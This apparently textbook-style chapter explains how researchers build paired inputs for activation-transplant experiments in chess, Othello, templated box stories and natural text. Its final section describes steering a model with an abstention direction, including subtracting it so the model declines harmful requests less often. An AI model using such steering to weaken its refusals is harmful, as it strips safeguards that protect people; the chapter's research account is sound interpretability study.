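If the input describes a position instead of a list of moves, a researcher can move a piece without having to construct a game that leads to the new position. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) does this with 100 pairs of prompts that show a language model a board of Xs and Os. Within each pair, one of the opponent's pieces stands on a different square. The same player moves next on both boards, but each board has a different single best move. As in the Othello example, the two boards differ in two squares.

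This experiment copies activations directly from the source at layer 25 of 28. The model then played the source's best move in 66 of the 100 pairs. When the activations came from an unrelated board, it played that board's best move in only 12. Layer 25 is close to the output, so its activations may encode a chosen move instead of the position. The low figure for unrelated boards does not rule this out, because their best moves may fall on squares that are already occupied on the target board.

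A chess position can be changed in many ways, most of them uninteresting. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) developed an automatic way to choose among these changes. They studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, without its usual search program. The network is a transformer with one sequence position for each of the 64 squares. It has no causal mask or reading order, so every square can exchange information with every other.

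Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether the chess network Leela considers its own future moves. They started from about 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's moves in that line a probability of at least 50% and a much weaker network gave each of them at most 10%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was fairly forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

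For each puzzle, the algorithm makes every change of three kinds, one at a time:

- It adds a pawn of either colour to an empty square.
- It removes a pawn.
- It moves any piece other than a pawn to an empty square.

It discards illegal positions, such as those where the player to move could capture the enemy king. This usually leaves a few hundred candidates, which then have to pass three tests.

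| Quantity | Condition for keeping the change | What the test removes |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's probability for the original best move | falls below 10% | changes that don't matter |
| The weaker network's log odds for that move | fall by no more than 0.2 | changes with an obvious effect, such as a pawn that attacks the target square |
| Leela's estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing | rises by no more than 0.1 | changes that offer a better move, such as a free queen |

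The log odds of a move with probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A fall of 0.2 takes a probability of 50% down to about 45%. Among the changes that pass, the algorithm picks the one that alters the weaker network's choice of moves the least. If $P$ and $Q$ are that network's move probabilities before and after the change, it minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

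where $D(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_i P_i \ln(P_i/M_i)$. The result is a pair of positions that look nearly the same to a weak player but require different moves from a strong one.

### What the chess pairs show

Jenner and colleagues used a form of noising in this study. They copied the activation of one square at one layer from the changed position into the original, and measured how far the log odds of the right move fell. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook delivers checkmate on h4. In early layers, the transplant has its largest effect at h6, where the two positions differ. In middle layers, the largest effect is at h4, the target of White's second move, and in late layers it is at g6, where the knight is about to go.

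The averages show the same pattern. At layer 10, a transplant on the target square of the player's second move lowers the log odds of the right first move by 1.88, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the first move's target and the changed square. That effect averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

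The evidence is that so much of the effect passes through a square where the player will move later, even though the change was somewhere else. An effect alone would not be evidence, because the algorithm keeps only changes that ruin the original move. The experiment also doesn't predict which move should replace the original one. It shows that the square carries something the right move depends on, but the pair doesn't isolate a record of the future move, because changing a piece can also affect threats, defences and the value of the whole position.

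Filtering with a weaker network makes simple explanations less likely, but it can exclude only the rules of thumb that the weaker network has learned. Leela has about 109 million parameters and the weaker network 390,000, so Leela may well have learned subtler ones that also respond to the change. Jenner and colleagues present other evidence for look-ahead, including attention heads that link the squares of future moves. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting a few puzzles, without tuning them on the results.

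The selection also changes the mixture of puzzles. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player sacrifices a piece there. Effects are generally weaker in the other 17%, so the averages mainly reflect sacrifices and may not be typical of chess.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted puzzles by which moves share a target square and found large differences between the groups. The attention head that stood out in the earlier study was important when the opponent recaptured on the target square of the player's first move and the player then moved elsewhere. When all three moves had different targets, no single head had a strong effect.

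Cruz also built pairs for 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines of play, using changes compatible with both. If the network compares the lines, damaging one should make it more likely to choose the other. Copying in the activation at a later target square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. This is better evidence that the network compares futures than a fall in the odds of a single move, since general damage to the network would not favour one particular alternative.

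### Positions that never had a history

The usual Leela network receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one. If a researcher moves a knight in the current position only, the earlier positions no longer lead to it. Jenner and colleagues tried leaving the history blank, repeating the current position, and inventing a legal but meaningless history. The network's output usually changed little but sometimes changed a lot, for reasons they could not identify.

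They therefore retrained the network to behave the same with or without a history, and gave it only the current position in all their experiments. The retrained network, which Cruz also used, plays as well as the original. But the results describe a slightly different network from the one people use, although some attention heads appeared to keep their functions.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, kept the original network. Every puzzle comes from a real game, so they downloaded and replayed the game to recover the history, then gave the changed position the same history as the unchanged one. The two inputs differ only in the current position, but the last step from that history to the changed position is no longer a legal move, which may produce unusual activations.

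To check whether the mismatched history mattered, they repeated the experiment with the current position in every history slot, and again with the retrained network. The qualitative results were the same, so the mismatch is unlikely to have caused the main pattern, though it may still affect individual puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues were mainly interested in puzzles where the right move ranks first in a middle layer but not in the final output. The move's final probability is already low in these puzzles, so a fall below 10% would show little. They instead required its log odds to fall by at least 1 and the position to become worse for the player. Of 8,648 such puzzles, 7,460 gave a usable pair. They dropped those where the squares they wanted to compare coincided, for example because the changed square was also the target of a future move, which left 5,597. The target squares of future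 moves again had unusually large effects.

### Different moves, same position

The opposite kind of pair has the same position but different move histories. For example, the chess openings 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and 1.Nf3 e5 2.e4 reach the same position. White moves a pawn to e4 and a knight to f3 in both, but in a different order.

| Stage | 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 | 1.Nf3 e5 2.e4 |
|---|---|---|
| After White's first move | white pawn on e4 | white knight on f3 |
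| After Black's reply | white pawn on e4, black pawn on e5 | white knight on f3, black pawn on e5 |
| After White's second move | white pawn on e4, black pawn on e5, white knight on f3 | white pawn on e4, black pawn on e5, white knight on f3 |

Two move orders that reach the same arrangement of pieces are different inputs to a network that reads lists of moves. If a network receives only the final arrangement, the inputs are identical and a transplant between them has no effect. The original Leela network also receives the earlier positions and a count of the moves since the last capture or pawn move, so its inputs still differ. The count is 1 after 2.Nf3 and 0 after 2.e4.

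Othello also has such pairs. The sequences d3, c3, c4 and c4, c3, d3 both end with black discs on c4, d3, d4, d5 and e4 and white discs on c3 and e5. Transplanting a site that holds only the current board from one game to the other should leave the prediction unchanged, so the pair can serve as a control. The last token differs, but adding the same White reply to both games fixes that, since any reply legal in one is legal in the other.

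Shared positions also affect what a test on new games can show. Li and colleagues trained a version of Othello-GPT without any game that opens with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Still, only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal moves. The network can't have memorised the missing move sequences, but its training data may have included some of the same boards, reached through other openings.

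## How are pairs made from templated stories?

Unlike a board game, a story about keys and boxes has no built-in rules, so the researcher has to write them, usually as a small program that records where everything is. A template then turns each event into a sentence. The researcher has more freedom than with chess or Othello, because they can choose a world in which many facts change independently.

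### From a simulator to a pair

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. A simulator stores the true state of the world and updates it after every event.
2. A template turns each event into a sentence with slots, such as "Put the [object] into Box [number]".
3. The researcher fills the slots from lists of names that all have the same number of tokens.
4. The researcher copies the story and changes one slot or one event, which gives the second input of the pair.
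5. The simulator runs both stories, and the researcher uses the results to work out the predicted answer.

Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, wrote a simulator for bAbI, a standard collection of short generated stories in which people walk between rooms and carry objects. The simulator stores where each person is, who holds each object and where each object is. If $H_t$ is the holder of an object after sentence $t$, and $P_{p,t}$ is the location of person $p$, the location of the object is

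$$O_t = \begin{cases} P_{H_t,t} & \text{if somebody holds it} \\ O_{t-1} & \text{if nobody holds it} \end{cases}$$

An object travels with its holder and otherwise stays where it is. Liu compared the simulator with the 11,000 answers supplied with one bAbI task, and all of them matched. This check matters for a transplant experiment because a mistake in the rules would produce wrong predicted answers, which could look like failures of the network.

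Take this story as the base:

> Mary is in the hall. Mary takes the key. Mary goes to the garden. Mary drops the key. Mary goes to the kitchen. The key is in the

The source has "office" in place of "garden". Running the rule on both stories gives:

| After the sentence in which Mary | Mary's location | Holder of the key | Key's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the key | hall | Mary | hall |
| goes to the garden or office | **garden / office** | Mary | **garden / office** |
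| drops the key | **garden / office** | nobody | **garden / office** |
| goes to the kitchen | kitchen | nobody | **garden / office** |

Midway through the story, the two worlds differ in where Mary is and where the key is. Mary's last walk takes her to the same place in both worlds, so the final states differ only in where the key is.

The two names also need to have the same number of tokens, so that replacing one with the other doesn't shift the words after it. Tang and colleagues use 100 objects whose names are all single tokens in the models they study. In pairs made from natural text, the words are seldom in matching positions.

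### Slots that can change independently

A templated story also has to stay coherent when a slot changes. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how language models answer questions about characters' beliefs. They found an existing collection of stories, BigToM, too limited for some of their pairs. One of its stories involves a flood and a gate that releases the water. If the second version keeps the gate closed, the rest of the story no longer makes sense because the flood still happens.

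They therefore wrote their own template, in which two characters work in a restaurant and each fills a container with a drink. The story is followed by a question about what one character believes a container holds. If that character neither filled the container nor saw the other do it, the right answer is "unknown". The researcher fills the template's slots from 103 names, 21 containers and 23 drinks, and nothing later in the story depends on the choice.

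In one set of pairs, the base has a question about Bob but a story about other people, so the answer is "unknown". The source has the same question and a story that includes Bob. If a transplant carries Bob's place in the story into the base run, the answer should change to a drink, such as "beer".

Prakash and colleagues ran their experiments on 80 sampled pairs that the model answered correctly. This selection is common, because getting the predicted answer after a transplant is weak evidence if the model can't do the task without one. But it means the results apply only to stories the model answers correctly.

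### The beaker experiment

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, carried out an early transplant between templated texts. Each text lists the contents of several beakers, in the form "the first beaker has 2 green", and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The researchers trained two existing language models, BART and T5, to predict the next instruction. Both have an encoder, which turns the text into activations, and a decoder, which writes the continuation from them.

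The two texts in a pair begin with the same list. One then drains all the liquid from one beaker, and the other drains all the liquid from a different beaker. Suppose these are the first and second beakers:

| | Base | Source | Predicted world after the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First beaker | empty | 2 green | empty |
| Second beaker | 3 red | empty | empty |

The researchers encoded both texts, then replaced the base text's activations for the words that introduce the second beaker with the source text's activations for the matching words. Every beaker's description has exactly eight tokens, so the words were easy to match.

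These texts differ in the contents of two beakers, so the predicted world matches neither text, as in the shapes task. A transplant that replaced the model's whole record with the source's would put liquid back into the first beaker.

Many next instructions are possible, so the experiment has no single predicted answer. The researchers sampled continuations and counted an instruction as consistent with an empty beaker if it didn't try to drain, pour or mix that beaker. They used templated text so that a program could check this.

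| Activations that the decoder received | Consistent with both beakers empty | With the first empty | With the second empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, unaltered | BART 20.4%, T5 37.9% | BART 96.2%, T5 93.0% | BART 21.6%, T5 40.8% |
| Source, unaltered | BART 16.1%, T5 29.1% | BART 24.1%, T5 37.9% | BART 87.7%, T5 87.2% |
| Base with the second beaker from the source | **BART 57.7%, T5 75.4%** | BART 86.7%, T5 86.8% | BART 64.8%, T5 84.5% |

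Some instructions leave both beakers alone by chance, since there are other beakers to choose from. The transplant raised the share of such instructions by about 37 percentage points over the unaltered base in each model. Even without a transplant, the models avoided the beaker that was actually empty only 87% to 96% of the time, so 100% would be an unrealistic target. The transplant also made BART worse at avoiding the first beaker, which was empty.

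The pairs don't separate a beaker's state from its history. The second beaker in the source is both empty and recently drained, so a model that merely avoids the beaker in the latest instruction would produce a similar result. Draining only part of the liquid in the source could distinguish the two explanations, because a partly drained beaker is still usable.

The method also depends on the encoder, which lets each position use information from later words as well as earlier ones. The activations at a beaker's description can therefore reflect a later sentence that drains the beaker. With a causal mask, transplanting these activations would do nothing, and a researcher would have to look for the difference from the drain instruction onwards.

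### Putting objects into boxes

A question about something the story never changes is too easy. Li and colleagues used a probe to read the final contents of each beaker from BART, and the probe was wrong for 13% of the beakers that no instruction had touched and 45% of those that an instruction had changed. In the box task, a text describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists up to 12 operations. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports accuracy on this task separately by the number of operations on the box in the question, because a model can copy the first description if there are none.

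Tang and colleagues used texts in which operations put, remove or move objects. They changed the task's original wording from "Box 1 contains the apple" to "The apple is in Box 1". Their texts end with "Box 1 contains the", so with the original wording a model could have found the same phrase earlier and copied the next word.

Even with a single put, CodeLlama-13B listed the full contents of the box correctly in only about 19% of the stories, because it usually named either the original objects or the new ones, but not both. But its first word was a correct object 91% of the time. The researchers kept the stories with a correct first word and measured only that word in the transplants.

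Their simplest pairs keep every sentence but replace all the objects. For example, the apple becomes a cup and the watch becomes a melon. Transplanting the outputs of attention heads between such texts showed which heads help the model name an object. In later layers, these heads were often the same whether the object came from the first description or from a put operation. In early layers, the heads that linked the object to its box mostly differed between the two cases, but one set could largely substitute for the other.

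If the two texts list the boxes in the same order, a signal such as "the second object in the list" has the same value in both. A transplant of that signal would leave the answer unchanged. The researchers therefore shuffled the phrases in the source as well as replacing the objects:

| | First description | Second description | First put | Second put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | apple in Box 1 | jade in Box 2 | map in Box 3 | photo in Box 1 |
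| Source | cake in Box 3 | orange in Box 1 | pear in Box 1 | pin in Box 3 |

The question in both texts is what Box 1 contains, and descriptions are shuffled only with descriptions and puts only with puts. The base's answers are apple and photo. Transplanting the other story's finished answers should produce orange and pear, while transplanting those answers' places in the list should produce jade and map. In the middle layers of CodeLlama-13B, transplants at the last word produced jade and map, although neither object is in Box 1 in either story.

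### When the changed story is impossible

Removal sentences are harder to vary. Suppose Box 2 contains the jar and the clock, Box 6 contains the pen, and the next sentence is "Remove the jar from Box 2".

| Change to the sentence | Is it possible? |
|---|---|
| Remove the jar from Box 4 | no, the jar is in Box 2 |
| Remove the pen from Box 2 | no, the pen is in Box 6 |
| Remove the clock from Box 2 | yes |

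Each object is in one box, so the object in the sentence determines the box number and the two slots can't change independently. Changing only one slot usually produces an *illegal source*, a story that breaks the rules of its world. The simulator then can't compute what happens next unless the researcher adds a rule for impossible instructions.

Tang and colleagues also point out that removal depends on the absence of a signal, which transplants are not designed to capture. Transplanting a "put" operation can make a new object appear in the answer, but to handle removal correctly, a model must leave an object out.

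The researchers therefore compared the model's output on texts with and without a removal. For example, one text might say that the apple and the cake are in Box 0, and the other would add "Remove the apple from Box 0". They measured how the extra sentence changed the model's score for "apple" as the next word. They used 500 stories in which the removal was from the box in the question and 500 in which it was from another box.

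Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the story, sometimes including the removed one. When the removed object's score rose, it rose less than the others, so the object fell in the ranking. A researcher who looked only at the score for "apple" could have missed this and concluded that the removal had no effect. The general rise almost disappeared when the prompt began with two solved examples. Tang and colleagues suggest that, without examples, the extra sentence also helps the model predict what kind of word should come next.

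The removed object also became a less likely answer when it was removed from a different box than the one in the question. This suggests that the model marks an object as gone from the whole story instead of from one box. Tang and colleagues call this mark a *remove tag*. Such a tag would explain the earlier result that erasing the removal signal brought the object back when done at the object's name but not at the box number.

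The template may contribute to this result. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the jar comes before the box number, so with a causal mask a tag at "jar" can't encode which box the jar is removed from. A template that names the box first might produce a different result.

Ordinary stories in this task can't reveal the problem because each object appears in only one box, so removing it from the story and removing it from its box lead to the same answer. The two lead to different answers in the 300 stories described earlier, which remove an object from the wrong box. Tang and colleagues wrote two more sets of 300 stories where the answers differ. In one, two boxes each hold an object with the same name, such as a pill, and the story removes one of them. In the other, the story removes an object and later puts it into another box.

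For stories where the model wrongly treated the object as gone, the researchers erased the tag at the object's name and checked whether the model then included the object in its answer.

| Stories | CodeLlama-13B: object wrongly gone | Restored by erasing the tag | Llama-3.1-70B: object wrongly gone | Restored by erasing the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
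| Two objects with the same name | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Removed, then put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The tag accounts for many of the failures in the first two rows. When an object leaves and returns, the model also has to put the two events in the right order, and erasing a tag doesn't provide that order. The last figure for the larger model is based on only a handful of stories, because that model made so few mistakes of this kind.

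Tang and colleagues also tried a transplant for removal, to test whether the remove sentence identifies its object by its place in the list. If it does, copying the sentence's activations from one story into another should remove the object at the corresponding place. This happened in only about 15% of 200 examples, even when they copied the activations for the whole sentence. Place in the list is therefore unlikely to be the main signal for removal, although it helps the model find objects that a story adds.

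### Looking for a running record

The simulator updates its state after every sentence, but a language model may not. The probing results described earlier suggested that models collect the relevant facts once the text identifies the box in question. Tang and colleagues also probed for a box's contents at the box number in each operation. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes were 88% accurate on objects mentioned in the story, but this figure is misleading because most objects are not in any given box. The probes found only 29% of the objects that were present, and only 13% of the objects they labeled as present were actually in the box.

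A model could also apply the operations one at a time after the question appears, each in a later layer than the last. In that case, the earlier contents of the box should be easiest to read in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues found no such order and conclude that the model combines the operations in parallel.

This differs from earlier findings that models trained to shuffle a row of objects combined actions in stages. Tang and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't need to do this for the box stories because every operation names its objects, so the model can look them up when needed.

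Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used stories that place a rabbit, a sock and a toy in three boxes and then swap the contents of two boxes without naming the objects. A swap is also easier to vary than a removal, because any two boxes can exchange contents.

The texts in each pair differ only in the words for one role, such as the object that should become the answer. For example, Box S might hold a sock in one text and a cup in the other. If the model updated the contents of the boxes after the swap, information about the sock should pass through the words for the boxes in the sentence describing the swap. In transplants on 300 pairs, the information instead went directly from the first mention of the sock to the end of the prompt. Oh and Demberg conclude that the model works out the effect of the swap when it retrieves the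 answer. Naming objects in the operations is therefore probably not the only reason models don't keep a running record, although these stories still name every object at the start.

Liu found similar evidence in the bAbI stories by trying to read each object's location from Qwen2.5-7B's activation at the end of each sentence. A linear probe was right only 42% of the time. Accuracy was 46% when the method read people's locations and the holders of objects separately, then applied the simulator's rule. It rose to 97% when the method also carried its estimates forward from one sentence to the next, even without access to later sentences. The activations evidently contain enough information about each event to reconstruct the world. But this doesn't show that the language model keeps the reconstructed state, because the method does the tracking itself.

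### Editing a single move

*Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Raman and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller changes than the box studies. Its stories place objects in lettered boxes, and the task is to identify where one of the objects ends up. Each edit changes either that object's starting place or the destination of its last move. For example, if a watch starts in Box A and moves to Box B, the edited story might send it to Box C instead.

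Changing an object's last destination is safer than changing its starting place, because no later event depends on the last destination. If the story says "Move the watch from Box A to Box B" and only the starting place is changed, the watch is no longer in Box A to be moved, and the story still ends by putting it into Box B. Changing the starting place therefore works best for objects that never move.

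The researchers tested GPT-2 XL on 100 pairs of stories with three boxes, three objects and two moves. They copied activations from the original story into the edited one and measured how far the original answer returned. Copying activations at the last mention of the object or its destination had a strong effect in early layers, but the effect faded around layers 20 to 40, apparently because the information had moved to later positions by then. Attention heads that mattered for the answer focused on the letter of the final box. But that letter is the answer, so a model that finds the watch's last move and copies the letter would give the same result without tracking the other boxes.

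In another task, the same study used edited texts that contradict themselves. The texts describe moves between abstract states, where a given action from a given state always leads to the same place. In the original text, action A leads from state a to state b and from state c to state d. The edit replaces c with a, so A now leads from a to both b and d. The edited text has no single correct continuation, so a transplant can test only whether the original answer comes back. Li and colleagues found that information about the changed state didn't reliably reach the final position. It is hard to tell whether this is because the models fail to use the state or because the contradiction disrupts them.

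### Changing the vocabulary

Every story from a template shares its wording with the others, so a model may rely on a cue that ordinary text doesn't contain. It may also guess from general knowledge, for instance that a key is likely to be in a drawer. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested the second possibility with stories about people tidying their rooms. They wrote three versions with different objects:

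| Version | Examples of objects |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | ring, key, scarf |
| Invented words | rint, kel, scact |
| Improbable | kidney, volcano, silence |

For every family of models, accuracy in the two unusual versions was within 3 percentage points of accuracy in the ordinary one, even though the stories with invented words were at least $10^{17}$ times less likely under the models. Knowledge of where people usually keep keys therefore can't explain most of the correct answers.

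However, the new words leave the sentence patterns almost unchanged. In the stories with two objects, the sentence describing each object's last move gives the old place first and the new place second. A model could answer by finding the last sentence about the object and taking the second place mentioned, whether the object is a key or a volcano. Varying the order of the places, or adding a later sentence that mentions the object without moving it, would test for this shortcut.

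Drożdż and Heilbron measured only the models' answers, and they note that answers alone can't identify the method a model uses. A researcher could repeat a transplant with each vocabulary to see whether the same site works for all. Invented words often split into several tokens, so the two names in a pair would need to have the same number of tokens.

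## How are pairs made from natural text?

Natural text has no simulator behind it and no slots to fill, so a researcher who changes one fact has to find every later word that depends on it. Take this short news report as the base:

> A thief took a painting from the town museum on Monday. It was hanging near the entrance, and its empty frame was in the car park. Police are still looking for the

The model should answer "painting". In the source, the thief takes something else:

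> A thief took three gold coins from the town museum on Monday. They were lying near the entrance, and their empty case was in the car park. Police are still looking for the

The variable is what the thief took, and the predicted answer after a transplant is "coins". Counting each word and punctuation mark as one token, the texts differ in all these ways:

| What changes | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
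| The fact itself | a painting | three gold coins |
| Pronouns | It, its | They, their |
| Agreement | was | were |
| Consequences of the fact | hanging, frame | lying, case |
| Number of tokens | 35 | 36 |
| Position of "museum" | 9 | 10 |

Any of these differences could affect the result. For example, if the researcher compares only the model's scores for "painting" and "coins", transplanting a site that encodes only grammatical number could raise the score for "coins" relative to "painting".

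Choosing an object that fits the rest of the report avoids most of the trouble. If the thief takes a mirror, nothing else has to change, because a mirror also hangs on a wall and has a frame, so the two texts differ in one word. But the experiment then covers only objects that fit, and the researcher has to find one for every text.

### How far one change spreads

*Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019) collected 29,849 five-sentence stories that people had rewritten to fit a changed fact, although not for transplant experiments. One worker changed the second sentence, and another edited the last three as little as possible to make the story coherent again. In one story, Pierre dresses up for Halloween as a vampire, in a black cape and white face paint. When he decides to be a werewolf instead, a brown sweater replaces the cape. *DTO* (2026), which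 studies the same task, has an example in which introducing rain changes sneezing and allergies to wet clothes and cold.

The problem is worst in these stories because the workers had to choose a change that made at least one later sentence inappropriate. A researcher building pairs for transplants would want a change that leaves every later sentence appropriate.

In *PASTA* (2022), Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues changed facts that the story never mentions. In one story, a drink spills in a car, which implies that its lid was loose. To make the lid tight, a worker has to rewrite the spill. Workers changed 1.48 of the five sentences on average, and the two versions shared 90.3% of their tokens. About one token in ten therefore differed, and a transplant might carry those differences along with the intended fact. The story also has no word for the lid's state where a researcher could start the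 search.

Making these changes by hand is difficult. Ghosh and colleagues found that even minor edits could make a story contradict itself. They reviewed the work of 136 people who already had strong records on the platform, judged 28 proficient, and used only those 28 for the second round.

### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can rewrite thousands of texts cheaply, but it also makes unrequested changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews. In one test, it was supposed to change only whether a review started with a vowel. It turned "My girlfriend" into "An ex-girlfriend", which changes the world the review describes. When it rewrote that version to start with a consonant, it wrote "My ex-girlfriend".

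RATE measures how much an attribute of a text, such as positive sentiment, affects a *reward model*, a network that scores responses and helps to train language models. To remove the effect of unwanted changes, it compares the first rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would mix the attribute's effect with the effects of everything else that changed.

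Let $R(y)$ be the reward model's score for text $y$, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w$, which is 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated effect for one text is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute} \\ R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

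RATE averages this over many texts. The rewriter produced both texts in each comparison, so its tendencies affect both. In the example above, both versions contain "ex-girlfriend".

Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, so the rewriter must be as likely to correct typos when it makes a review negative as when it makes one positive. Their effect on the score must also simply add to the effect of everything else. If $W$ is the attribute, $Z$ everything that rewriting never changes, and $\xi$ everything that it may change by accident, then

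$$R = R_{W,Z}(W, Z) + R_\xi(\xi)$$

To test the method, they needed an attribute with no real effect. A reward model shouldn't care whether a review starts with a vowel, but it does penalise typos. The researchers therefore put typos into reviews that started with a vowel and left the others alone. In this example, they misspelled 30% of the words:

| Version | Opening words | Score |
|---|---|---|
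| Original | It wsa great to see | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | Great to see | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | It was great to see | −5.6 |

GPT-4o corrected the typos in its rewrite, so comparing the original with the rewrite wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the review's score by 2 points. RATE compares the two rewrites, which have the same score, and finds no effect. Across the whole collection, the error from using a single rewrite grew as the researchers added typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

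For a transplant, a researcher could have a model change the painting into coins and then back, and use the two rewritten texts as source and base. This would remove differences that the rewriter introduces in both directions, such as tidier spelling. The texts would still differ in their pronouns, which are plural only when the text has coins. That change depends on the direction of the rewrite, which breaks the first assumption.

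RATE's guarantee also applies only to an average. If one rewrite adds a detail that the other lacks, a transplant between them can carry that detail. Averaging over many pairs cancels such effects only if they are additive, and later layers may combine the detail with the intended fact non-additively.

*VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to study language models as judges, treats the difference between two versions as the sum of the intended change, accidental changes to content that should have stayed the same, other side effects of rewriting, and noise. Its checks don't have to remove every error, but the unwanted parts must be small compared with the intended change. The same standard makes sense for transplants, although a change that looks small on the page may not be small in the activations.

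Even an edit that changes only the intended words can have effects unrelated to the fact. When Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions in *Compared to What?*, the language model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence, which should make no difference, changed 14.1% of the answers. Yang and colleagues call any edit to a variable a compound treatment, because it also changes the wording. They recommend comparing its effect with that of a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens.

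This is less of a problem if the transplant has to produce "coins", because general sensitivity to wording is unlikely to produce that particular word. But if the researcher counts any change of answer, or any fall in the probability of "painting", as a success, a transplant from a paraphrase might succeed just as well.

### Regenerating the text under the same random draws

Another way to get a second text is to let the model write it again with the same luck. A language model usually picks each word at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. One way to do this is to add a random number to each word's score and choose the word with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a particular bell-like but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution, this reproduces the model's probabilities exactly:

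$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\,\big[\,\ell_t(w) + u_t(w)\,\big]$$

Here $\ell_t(w)$ is the model's score for word $w$ at position $t$, and $u_t(w)$ is the random draw. Fixing the draws also fixes the text.

Suppose "painting" has a score of 2.0 and a draw of 0.3, while "mirror" has a score of 1.0 and a draw of 0.9. The model writes "painting" because its total, 2.3, is higher than 1.9. If a change to the model lowers the score for "painting" to 1.5, its total falls to 1.8 and the model writes "mirror". Where the change doesn't affect the scores, the model writes the same words as before.

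Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, used this method to see what a sentence would have been if an altered model had written it. When the original random draws are unknown, their algorithm samples draws that would have made the original model choose each word in the sentence, then reuses them with the altered model.

The researchers applied the method to a version of GPT2-XL whose weights had been edited to try to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They took 75 sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris and generated a counterpart for each. Only 54.6% of the counterparts put the museum in Rome, and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too. In one pair, the Louvre's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date changed from 1308 to 1108.

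The edit also affected sentences that had nothing to do with the Louvre. When the models continued the openings of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, the original continuation and its counterpart typically differed by an edit distance of 10% to 15%. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the extra changes in the Louvre sentences come either from side effects of the edit or from links the model has learned between a city and what usually follows it. Small differences also grow, because each new word becomes part of the context for the next.

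Their framework also allows a researcher to force a particular word without changing the model. For example, one could replace "a painting" with "three gold coins" and let the model regenerate the rest of the report under the same draws. The pronouns and verbs would then probably agree with the new phrase without manual editing.

The Louvre sentences suggest that other facts would change too, many of them things the model associates with coins. These changes would accompany the intended one across many pairs, so a larger sample wouldn't average them out. Each draw is also tied to a token position. "Three gold coins" is one token longer than "a painting", so each later word would get its neighbour's draw, and even a sentence unrelated to the coins could come out differently.

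### A shared template or separate datasets?

Researchers can also turn natural questions into templates by replacing one phrase with a slot. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared such pairs with examples from separate datasets. They studied three reasons why a model should decline to answer:

| Reason | The model should decline | The model can answer |
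|---|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| The subject doesn't exist | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| The request is harmful | a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door | a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan |

For each reason, they subtracted the mean activation on answerable questions from the mean activation on the others:

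$$r = \bar{x}^{+} - \bar{x}^{-}$$

They then added this direction to the activations of Qwen3-4B to make it decline more often, or subtracted it to make it decline less often. Any consistent difference between the two sets of questions becomes part of $r$. If the harmful requests come from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, $r$ may also include differences in length, topic or style.

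The directions from 64 pairs with shared templates had a larger effect than those from separate datasets for all three reasons, whether the researchers added or subtracted them. But the test questions came from the same template procedure, which may have favoured the directions from the pairs. A language model, Kimi K3, both wrote and checked the pairs, so its tendencies may have influenced them.

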